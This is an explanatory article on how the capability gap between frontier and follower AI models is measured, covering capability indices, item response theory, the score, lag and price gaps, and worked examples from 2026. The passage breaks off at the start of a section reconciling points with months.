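# Measuring the quality-adjusted capability gap between frontier and follower AI models

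## What it means for one AI model to be behind another

The capability gap between AI models is the distance between the most capable model at a given time and the models that later match it. Some months after a company releases a model that answers harder questions or writes better software than any before it, another model nearly always does about as well on the same tests, and it is often cheaper to use or free to download. The size of the gap matters to companies choosing a model and to governments worried about who can get hold of a dangerous capability.

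Two measurements in May 2026 gave very different estimates of the gap. On 29 May, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Four weeks earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a downloadable model and the strongest Chinese one it had evaluated so far, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

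A similar disagreement followed in the summer, after the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a popular composite score and matched it to an American model released 3.4 months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched it to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. The difference could come from the tests, the tasks they cover or the method of counting months. It helps to define "behind" before blaming any of these.

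### Models, prices and benchmarks

The models compared here are large language models, which are programs that take in text and write text, including computer code, in reply. Training one produces a long list of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

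If the developer publishes a model's weights, it is an *open-weight model*, and anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter it. Open source is a stricter condition. Its standard definition requires an account of the training data, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined met this requirement. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights private and lets customers send requests to the model.

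Those requests usually go through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. The seller measures this text in *tokens*, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word, and posts one price per million tokens going in and usually a higher one per million coming out. DeepSeek charged $1.74 and $3.48 for V4 Pro when CAISI tested it; Moonshot charged $3 and $15 for Kimi K3, according to thezvi in *On Kimi K3*. Open-weight models have API prices too, since most users would rather rent a very large model than run one. These are all list prices. Zhu (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence* that bulk discounts and private contracts can lower the real price, but the public record does not show by how much.

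A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of multiple-choice science questions that experts can answer but most other people cannot. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a software tool in a different programming language. No benchmark covers everything, so several organisations combine results from many benchmarks into a *capability scale*, which gives each model a single number. The four-month figure is based on one such scale, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

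### Frontier and follower

The *frontier model* on a given date is the most capable model available on that date. The term *public frontier* explicitly excludes unreleased models. On 3 December 2026, the public frontier was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to the ranking used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

A *follower* is a model that reaches a capability level after a frontier model has reached it. A frontier model does not become a follower when a newer model overtakes it. GPT-5 had the highest score on Epoch AI's scale when OpenAI released it in August 2025. By late April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored eight points higher, but GPT-5 was still not a follower, because it had reached its own level first. One company can release both frontier models and followers. In the same week as GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scored about nine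 points lower, at a level that earlier closed models had already reached.

Most discussion of followers concerns Chinese developers, chiefly DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. The last of these is a fair specimen. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, it has released language models since 2021, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange, as CAISI recounts. These companies' models have many users. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. (OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests on to many different models, so this leaves out customers who deal with a developer directly.)

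Another group is open-weight developers outside China, including Mistral in France and Meta, Google and, more recently, Amazon in the United States. Amazon's Ergo was the leading American open-weight model in early December 2026.

The easiest followers to overlook are the small, cheap versions that frontier companies make of their own models, with names like "mini" and "nano". GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, scores 148.7 on Epoch AI's scale, close to the 150.0 of GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship from seven months earlier. Some followers are small enough to run at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models which fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

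### Points, months and money

There are three common ways to say how far a follower is behind, and they have different units.

The *score gap* is the difference between two models' scores on a capability scale at one date. The *lag* is the time between a frontier model reaching a capability level and a follower reaching it. The *price gap* is the difference in price between models of equal capability or, where capability differs, the extra price of the better model.

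A score gap means little without its scale. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind on Epoch AI's scale. CAISI, using its own scale, put DeepSeek V4 Pro 460 points behind GPT-5.5. In December, Raschka found a 31-point gap between the leading closed and open-weight models on a third index. Because the scales differ, these figures don't show whether the gap grew or shrank.

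Months are the same length for everyone, but a lag in months depends on how and when it is measured. scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now, from a forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The forward-looking lag requires a forecast, so published figures are nearly always backward-looking. A backward-looking lag also grows as time passes, even if neither the follower nor the model it matched changes. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, by Raschka's count, when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December.

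The gap can also grow when measured in one of the three units while it shrinks in another. Suppose one company, Alder, makes the frontier model and another, Birch, makes the follower. Alder's best score starts at 100, then rises by one point a month in the first year and two points a month in the second.

| | End of year one | End of year two |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's score | 112 | 136 |
| Birch's score | 104 | 124 |
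| Score gap | 8 points | 12 points |
| Lag (time since Alder was at Birch's score) | 8 months | 6 months |
| Alder's price per million tokens | $10 | $10 |
| Birch's price per million tokens | $2 | $5 |
| Price gap (extra price of Alder's model) | $8 | $5 |

Birch's lag behind the frontier has shrunk by two months, but its capability gap has grown by four points. Both can happen at once because when progress speeds up, the frontier gains more capability each month, so a follower with a shorter lag can still be further behind in capability. The price gap has also narrowed, but only because Birch raised its price.

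Something like this seems to have happened in the summer of 2026. thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind the closed frontier and added, "This is less months than before, but the months are denser now." yaroslavvb matched GLM-5.2 to a model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model by then scored 60 on the same index, compared with GLM-5.2's 51. The gaps in months and in points can also grow together. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag of open-weight models rose from three months to four, and its estimate of the score gap rose from about 7 points to 8.

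Mozilla describes the price gap in a typical way, reporting that in September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. Whether that is a bargain depends on what the three points are worth to the buyer, which neither number measures.

### Behind whom?

Part of the confusion over lags comes from running together comparisons that involve many of the same models.

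One comparison is between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI's four-month estimate is for this gap, and it shows how far behind the models that anyone can download and run are. Another comparison is between the Chinese and American AI industries. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed.

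The open-versus-closed and Chinese-versus-American comparisons can still give different answers. In May 2024 a Chinese model passed the original GPT-4, fourteen months after its release. Two months later Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, which Raschka puts 71 days behind the closed frontier at launch. For a while, open models were close to the frontier and Chinese models were not. The positions had reversed by December 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo about six. A change of policy at one company could make the comparisons diverge again. Alibaba already sells some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only through an API. If every Chinese developer did this with its strongest models, the open-weight lag would immediately lengthen but the Chinese lag would not change.

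CAISI and Epoch AI reached different answers in May 2026 because they ran different tests and counted the months differently. CAISI's chart compared China with the United States, while Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones, but both were in effect comparing Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro is both Chinese and open-weight, and so is Kimi K2.6, one of the highest-scoring open-weight models in Epoch AI's data that spring.

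Nobody outside the companies can properly compare public models with the ones that laboratories have not released. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but according to its documentation, staff had a model of that name from 24 February, six weeks earlier. scaling01, who reports this, adds that it may not have been the same version. A lag that starts from the announcement misses those weeks. Followers also have private models before release, so the error in a lag between two laboratories depends on which of them waits longer. For most purposes, only the public frontier has dates and scores, and published lags are measured against it.

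### What "quality-adjusted" means

The term "quality-adjusted" comes from price statistics. If a laptop costs the same as it did last year but runs twice as fast, its quality-adjusted price has fallen, because the buyer gets more computer for the money. For AI models, quality means capability, so a quality-adjusted comparison holds capability fixed and compares what each seller charges for it, or when each developer first reached it.

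A list of benchmark scores doesn't give a single measure of how far one model is behind another. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both got 96% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but GPT-5.5 led 96% to 90% on GPQA Diamond and 78% to 44% on PortBench. The gap is therefore zero, six or 34 points, depending on the benchmark. Any overall figure depends on how we combine the scores and, just as much, on which benchmarks we include. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models only two months old.

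Comparisons over several years are harder still. Zhu observes that no benchmark has scores for every model, and that benchmarks become less useful as models approach full marks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, dealt with this by setting the best result of each era to 100 and scoring the other models of that era against it. This works within an era but not across eras, because a 95 from 2024 and a 95 from 2026 represent very different abilities.

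Token prices alone are also a poor guide to what a model costs to use. CAISI found GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro to be similarly capable. At Zhu's mix of three input tokens per output token, a million tokens cost about $1.69 from GPT-5.4 mini and $2.18 from DeepSeek. But when CAISI totaled each model's cost on tasks both could solve, DeepSeek's was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Models use different numbers of tokens for the same task, and DeepSeek charged about a fifth as much as OpenAI for cached input.

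Tracking average prices over time can mislead even about whether capability is getting cheaper. Zhu found that the average list price of the benchmarked models on sale rose slightly between January 2025 and July 2026. The price of a given level of capability fell over the same period, because new models offered more capability for about the same money.

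## Putting models on one capability scale

The simplest way to turn a list of benchmark scores into one number is to average them. With CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, averaging would put two models in the wrong order. DeepSeek did at least as well as GPT-5.4 mini on all eight benchmarks that both models completed. But GPT-5.4 mini has no score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, because of technical problems with its run, and DeepSeek scored only 46% on it. If we average the available scores, GPT-5.4 mini comes out ahead, 72.8% to 72.1%, because its average leaves out a hard test.

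Averaging only the shared tests would fix this case, but models released years apart share hardly any, because when a benchmark becomes too easy, its replacement is too hard for old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on it, although GPT-2 was much better.

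Averages also treat every percentage point as equal. A model that improves from 50% to 51% has barely changed, going from 1 right answer per wrong one to 1.04. A model that improves from 98% to 99% has halved its mistakes, going from 49 right answers per wrong one to 99. *AI Measurement Science*, from the Stanford AIMS Lab, argues more broadly that average accuracy shows little about why a model succeeds or how its abilities carry over to other tasks. The lab recommends borrowing from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, where researchers faced these problems decades ago.

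### Ability and difficulty

Educational testers often have to compare students who took different exams. Their method, *item response theory*, estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, based on which questions each student answered correctly. In AI evaluation, the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions.

It's easiest to build the formula from odds. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 75% chance is odds of 3. Suppose that each model has an ability A, each task has a difficulty B, and the odds of the model solving the task are A/B. Doubling a model's ability then doubles its odds on every task, and doubling a task's difficulty halves every model's odds on it. If we take logarithms, the ratio becomes a difference:

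log(p / (1 − p)) = θᵢ − δⱼ

Here p is the probability that model i solves task j, θᵢ is the log of the model's ability and δⱼ is the log of the task's difficulty. Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)) = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, two units to 88% and three to 95%. Each unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7 but adds fewer percentage points near the top, so the curve accounts for the fact that scores can't exceed 100%.

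This is the one-parameter version, in which difficulty is the only parameter describing a task. CAISI uses it because it is simple and predicts results well. Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the table of successes and failures. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. Ability and difficulty can be estimated together because each model attempts many tasks and many models attempt each task, which gives far more results than unknowns.

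Missing results matter less once the difficulties are known. For example, CAISI had results for DeepSeek on only some of the 285 hacking challenges in its CTF-Archive-Diamond benchmark, so it used the fitted model to estimate DeepSeek's score on the whole set at 32%.

### What 460 points means

CAISI scales its ability estimates so that a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, as in chess ratings. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points. GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task should therefore be about 14 times DeepSeek's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14).

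That doesn't mean it solves fourteen times as many tasks. The effect on the probability depends on how hard the task is:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

CAISI gives each score a 95% margin of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the gap is about 40 points, and the odds ratio could be from 11 to 18.

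The benchmark totals show a smaller gap between these two models. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of CTF-Archive-Diamond and DeepSeek an estimated 32%, an odds ratio of about five. Part of the discrepancy arises because a benchmark mixes tasks that both models nearly always solve with tasks that neither can solve, which brings the totals closer together even if the odds on every task differ fourteenfold. But on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software bugs to fix, the totals were 81% and 74%, an odds ratio of only 1.5. The mixture of difficulties would have to be extreme to produce a ratio that small. The two models are probably closer on this kind of work than their overall scores imply, which is a problem for any scale that gives each model one number.

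### Adding discrimination

In the one-parameter formula, all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Real tests don't. A badly worded question, for instance, may defeat a good model nearly as often as a poor one. The usual remedy is to give each question a second parameter, its *discrimination* or slope, α:

p = σ(αⱼ(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A large α makes the S-curve steep, so a small difference in ability changes the result a lot. The same formula can describe a whole benchmark, with p as the expected score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty on its Epoch Capabilities Index: ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08. A model needs about 13 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML.

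A benchmark's slope depends largely on how much its questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a few points on the capability scale. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* describes this as a design trade-off, in which a wider mix of difficulties lets a benchmark measure a wider range of ability, but less precisely.

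Discrimination makes the formula more realistic, but the same gap then multiplies the odds of success by a factor that depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 at 158.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.2 in the summer of 2026. With the slopes above, this gap of 9.4 points should raise the score on ARC-AGI from 69% to 94%, which multiplies the odds by seven. On WeirdML it should raise the score from 58% to 74%, which only doubles them. The gap on CAISI's scale, by contrast, multiplies the odds by fourteen on every benchmark.

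### Linking old tests to new ones

Two models that never took the same test can still go on one scale if other models connect them. Suppose a model from 2023 scores 50% on an old test and a model from 2024 scores 88% on it. With slopes of one, the 2024 model is two units better. Later, the 2024 model scores 12% on a new test and a model from 2026 scores 50%, which is another two units. The 2026 model is therefore four units above the 2023 model.

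A test that links generations in this way is an *anchor benchmark*. If its slope and difficulty are both unknown, estimating them takes at least two connecting models, and in practice many more, because scores are noisy.

Zhu chose anchor benchmarks by a rule fixed in advance. Each needed at least ten scores from models released before July 2024 and ten from later ones, and the later models' scores still had to differ enough to be informative. Zhu first fitted the ten benchmarks that qualified, without any others, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while placing everything else. This keeps a new benchmark with few scores from distorting the whole scale, but any fault in an anchor affects where every model is placed. CAISI keeps retired benchmarks in its fit to help connect early models with recent ones. Its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 doesn't show results for older tests such as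 MMLU Pro and Cybench, but the fit still uses their old scores.

Linking determines how far apart the models are, but not where zero is. We can add 50 to every ability and difficulty without changing any difference or predicted score. Once benchmarks have slopes, the size of a unit is arbitrary too, because we can double all the abilities and difficulties, halve all the slopes, and get the same predicted scores. Ho and colleagues set both the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an old and easy benchmark, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published Epoch index places the same two models at 130 and 150. GPT-5 is thus 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the paper's scale and 15% higher on the index's, but neither percentage is meaningful because both depend on where zero was placed.

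Changing the scale's zero point or unit doesn't affect how gaps compare with one another. Ho and colleagues suggest using the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as the unit of progress, since many researchers have used both models. On that measure, OpenAI's o1-mini was about half a unit better than GPT-4.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from a 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues. They used least squares to fit model abilities and benchmark difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

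Item response theory normally uses the result on each question, but the Epoch index uses each model's overall score on a benchmark because developers and testers often publish nothing more detailed. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would therefore make it count double, even though the models' answers hadn't changed. They also suspect that the fit exaggerates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since hardly any models have done well on them yet.

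Of the 4,605 scores in the table that Zhu drew from Epoch AI's database, Epoch AI measured 23% itself, 34% came from other organisations' leaderboards, and 26% came from the companies that made the models. The rest are unattributed. Companies can bias the scores by choosing which results to publish. Epoch AI says its own tests and the independent leaderboards reduce this bias because their results are published whatever the outcome.

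Since the paper, Epoch AI has switched to Bayesian fitting, which gives a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope. A model's published score is the average of its range, and its 90% interval leaves out the top and bottom 5%. Epoch AI includes only models with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about ability. The calculation doesn't use release dates, developers' names or computing power, so it doesn't assume that scores rise over time.

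Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because their scores are fixed by definition, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two. In Epoch AI's summer table, GPT-5.5 lay between 156.4 and 161.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro between 147.5 and 151.2, so there is little doubt that GPT-5.5 was better. Models at the top were much harder to rank, with Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, and intervals about six points wide. In May, Epoch AI had published a wider and more lopsided interval for GPT-5.5, from 155.4 to 165.8, though a different method of calculating intervals may explain some of the change.

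The top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had been improving by 6 points a year. By late 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, which ranks that model among 240 models, was 173. That is 23 points above GPT-5, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

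Scores should be compared within a single fit, because new data can change the scores of old models. Claude Opus 4.5 had 150.0 in the summer table and has 152 on its own page, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 153. The gap between them shrank from three points to about one, although neither model had changed.

### Artificial Analysis and its two indices

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices, publishes the widely quoted Intelligence Index. The index is a weighted average of test scores and doesn't use item response theory. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which combines nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Each category is worth a quarter of the total.

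Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself under standard conditions, which avoids the problem of missing scores. It also publishes each test's weight, so anyone can see how a model earned its points. On most tests, a score is the share of tasks the model completes correctly. The largest exception is AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, where a model's score depends partly on comparisons with other models' work. The company turns the results into a rating, subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. Since AA-Briefcase carries 15% of the weight, 200 rating points are worth 1.5 points on the index.

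The average is comparable over time only while the tests stay the same, and Artificial Analysis keeps changing them because the best models outgrow them. For version 4.0, it replaced tests that the leading models had mastered. The new ones were hard enough that top models scored 50 or below, VentureBeat reported. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63, the highest of any model. On version 4.3, in September, the same model scored 51, and the new leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 53. A plot of the top score by month would therefore show a ten-point drop caused by the change of version. The blogger datamager recovered old leaderboards from the Internet Archive and found that one change of version had moved published scores by about 30% on average.

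Artificial Analysis now has a Progress Index for comparisons over time. The company describes it as a single, consistent scale, estimated with item response theory so that models released years apart can be compared. Its *AI Trends* page uses the Progress Index to chart open-weight models against closed ones and countries against each other, and the Intelligence Index to rank today's leading models. This division seems right, because a chart that covers several index versions needs a common scale. Either index can be used to measure the gap between two current models, as long as both scores come from the same version.

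### Is capability one number?

Every scale described so far rates a model with a single number. A model with a higher score can still be less likely to succeed at some tasks, whether proving a theorem, fixing a bug or reading a map, so it matters how much the single number leaves out.

A single ability score predicts much of a model's benchmark performance. Using only that score and each benchmark's difficulty and slope, Ho and colleagues accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Zhu found that the ten anchors mostly rank models alike, with a typical rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ability scores also track an outside measure, the *time horizon* used by the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50%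 success rate. The ability scores in the Ho paper accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon, compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark.

Much of this agreement may come from comparing models of very different ages. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size predicts spelling rather well, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Similarly, models from 2026 beat models from 2023 at nearly everything, so even separate skills would rise together. Zhu found a rank correlation of 0.88 between ability and release date across 757 models. Zhu counted this in the scale's favour, and it does show that the scale tracks progress, but it also shows that release date alone could explain much of the variation. Zhu concluded that any link between the scores and performance beyond these benchmarks was "not established".

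The single number works less well for comparing models of about the same age. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found two main patterns in the scores. The first was general ability, and Burnham named the second "Claudiness", a tendency to be good at coding and poor at vision and mathematics.

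CAISI's table contains a similar case. Claude Opus 4.6 was 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which should triple the odds of solving any task. Yet DeepSeek scored 97% to Opus's 92% on one set of competition mathematics problems and was slightly ahead on two other mathematics tests. The tests are small, scores on them are near the maximum, and chance may explain some of the result, but a threefold advantage in the odds should have shown up in at least one of the three.

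Psychometricians can also fit several abilities per model instead of one, but that needs many more scores and gives no single measure of how far behind a follower is. A more modest option is to keep the general scale and add others for particular fields, as CAISI does for cybersecurity and Epoch AI does for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The general scale is most reliable for models several years apart. A follower and the frontier are usually less than a year apart, so differences in specialisation can account for a large part of the measured gap.

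### Ranks and distances

Some capability scores may be reliable only for ranking models, not for measuring the gaps between them, even though the scores have decimals and can be subtracted. Such scores are like the finishing places in a race, which show who beat whom but, unlike times, don't show by how much.

If we stretched the upper half of a capability scale and squeezed the lower half, the models would stay in the same order. The original logistic curve would no longer fit the benchmark scores, but a suitably bent curve would fit them exactly as well as the original did before. The distances between models therefore depend on using the logistic curve, a choice that is reasonable but not required by the scores.

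On CAISI's scale, that decision at least gives distance a definite meaning, as a ratio of odds, to the extent that the formula holds. Epoch AI says that a ten-point rise on its own index should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other measures of progress need not rise in step with it. When the index started, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can handle. At that rate, the average gap of eight points between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 would be a threefold difference in time horizon. Progress that is linear in index points is exponential in hours, and the benchmark scores provide no basis for choosing between the two measures.

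The distances can also be checked against each other. Claude Opus 4.6 falls between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on both CAISI's scale and Epoch AI's, and its relative position between them shouldn't depend on either scale's origin or unit. CAISI puts it 43% of the way up from DeepSeek to GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI puts it 61% of the way. The two results could still be consistent, because Opus 4.6 would also be 43% of the way up on Epoch AI's scale if it were at the bottom of its Epoch interval. The two scales therefore agree on the order of the three models but leave real doubt about whether Opus 4.6 is closer to GPT-5.5 or to DeepSeek.

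How much this matters depends on what we use the scale for. To say which model leads, or when a frontier model first reached a follower's level, we only need the order of the models. To calculate an average score gap or a price per point of capability, we also need the distances between models, which are less stable. When Zhu removed six suspect benchmarks and refitted the scale, the distances changed but the ranking hardly did.

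## Measuring the lag in months

Once models are ordered on a capability scale, a common way to measure a follower's lag is to find the first frontier model that scored as high and count the days between the two releases. People also measure lags from fixed levels of capability or from the frontier's average rate of progress. These methods can disagree because the frontier advances in jumps, weeks or months apart, and the scores are uncertain by several points. As a result, two careful people can use the same data and get lags that differ by more than half.

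### Three methods

The *look-back* method starts from the follower:

1. Write down the follower's score S and its release date D.
2. Find T, the earliest date on which any frontier model had scored S or more.
3. The lag is D − T.

yaroslavvb and Raschka both count this way. The method needs only the order of the models.

*Threshold crossing* starts from a level of capability:

1. Choose a set of levels, such as every five points on the scale.
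2. At each level, start a clock when the first closed model reaches it, and stop the clock when the first open-weight model does.
3. Average the times.

Epoch AI did this for all levels at once in October 2025. It plotted the best closed score and the best open score over time and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines.

The *trend-line* method starts from the frontier's rate of progress:

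1. Fit a straight line to the scores of frontier models by release date. The slope r is the frontier's rise in points per year.
2. Subtract the follower's score from the frontier's score on the same date to get the score gap G.
3. The lag in years is G / r.

Unlike the look-back, this method depends on the distances between models' scores and on where the line begins. An eight-point gap is about seven months at the reasoning era's rate of 14 points a year, but 16 months at the earlier rate of six. CAISI starts its lines at o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model, and includes only models that beat every previous model from the same country. On its chart, the lag is the horizontal distance from a follower's score to the American line.

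### One follower, three answers

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. In Epoch AI's May table it scored 151.6, more than any earlier open-weight model. These are the closed models that set new records on the same table from the middle of 2025:

| Closed model | Release date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.1 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.2 |
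| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to score 151.6 or higher. It came out 153 days before Kimi K2.6, so the lag is 5.0 months.

The trend-line estimate uses the best closed score on 20 April, which was GPT-5.4 Pro's 157.7. The gap is 6.1 points, or 5.3 months at 14 points a year.

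Threshold crossing gives a longer lag if we use round-number thresholds. Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model to reach a score of 150, which GPT-5 had reached 256 days (8.4 months) earlier. The extra three months come from slow progress at the frontier between August and November 2025, when the best closed score rose by only 0.2 points before Gemini 3 Pro raised it by more than three in a day. The frontier therefore reached levels just below and just above that jump months apart, although a follower can pass both at once.

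The trend-line and look-back results soon diverged too. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. The score gap grew to 7.8 points and the trend-line lag to 6.6 months. The look-back lag grew by only three days, because a new record doesn't change the date the frontier passed 151.6.

### How the levels matter

We can repeat the threshold calculation at other levels in the same May table:

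| Level | First closed model | First open-weight model | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Phi-4, December 2024 | 5.7 months |
| 135 | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| 140 | o1, December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated), May 2025 | 5.3 months |
| 145 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Qwen3-235B (updated), July 2025 | 4.0 months |
| 150 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8.4 months |
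| 155 | GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | None by 28 May 2026 | More than 3.7 months |

The five completed waits average 5.6 months, but small changes in the levels can change individual waits by several months. The original DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.86. If we had set the third level at 139.8 instead of 140, R1 would have crossed it 34 days after o1, reducing the wait from 5.3 months to 1.1. Averaging over every possible level, as Epoch AI did, removes the arbitrary choice of round numbers but not the error in the scores themselves.

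### Carrying the uncertainty through

Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a score interval from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score was at the bottom of this range, the first closed model to reach it was GPT-5, and the lag is 8.4 months. If the true score was at the top, no closed model had reached it by 20 April, and Kimi K2.6 was the best model in the world until GPT-5.5 Pro overtook it three days later by less than a tenth of a point. The trend-line method gives a similar range, from 8.0 months behind the frontier to 1.3 months ahead.

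Taken at face value, the interval puts Kimi K2.6, one of the best-known open-weight models of the spring, somewhere between eight months behind and slightly ahead. This overstates the uncertainty, because it varies Kimi K2.6's score while holding every other model's fixed. In the table, the upper limit is 7.7 points above the score for Kimi K2.6, 7.6 for GPT-5 and 7.9 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5's score is 150 by definition, so an interval that reaches 157.6 can hardly reflect uncertainty about GPT-5 alone. Much of the error seems to be shared, so whatever raises one model's score tends to raise its neighbours' scores too, and the differences between them vary less than the separate intervals suggest.

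Errors shared by two models' scores cancel when both scores come from the same fit of the scale. Epoch AI therefore compares the models within each run of a *bootstrap*. In each run, it draws a random sample from its benchmark scores, with some scores appearing more than once and others not at all, and refits the whole scale. It then checks whether the follower scored higher than the frontier model. It repeats this many times.

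CAISI's intervals are much narrower. If the 460 points between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 correspond to the eight months that CAISI reported, its margin of 28 points is about two weeks. But that margin doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of benchmarks or the one-parameter formula. The trend line adds more uncertainty because it is fitted to only the few models that set national records. CAISI shades a 95% confidence band around each line to show which other straight lines would fit those models about as well. The steeper the line, the smaller the error in months for a band of a given height.

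New models have the least data at the time when people most want to know how far behind they are. In its preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, CAISI estimated the model's hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and the interval was wider than for any other model on the chart.

### Why eight points became four months

Epoch AI's averages for 1 January to 28 May 2026, both calculated from the same scores, were a score gap of eight points and a lag of four months. These figures seem inconsistent, because at the frontier's usual pace an eight-point gap should equal a lag of about seven months.

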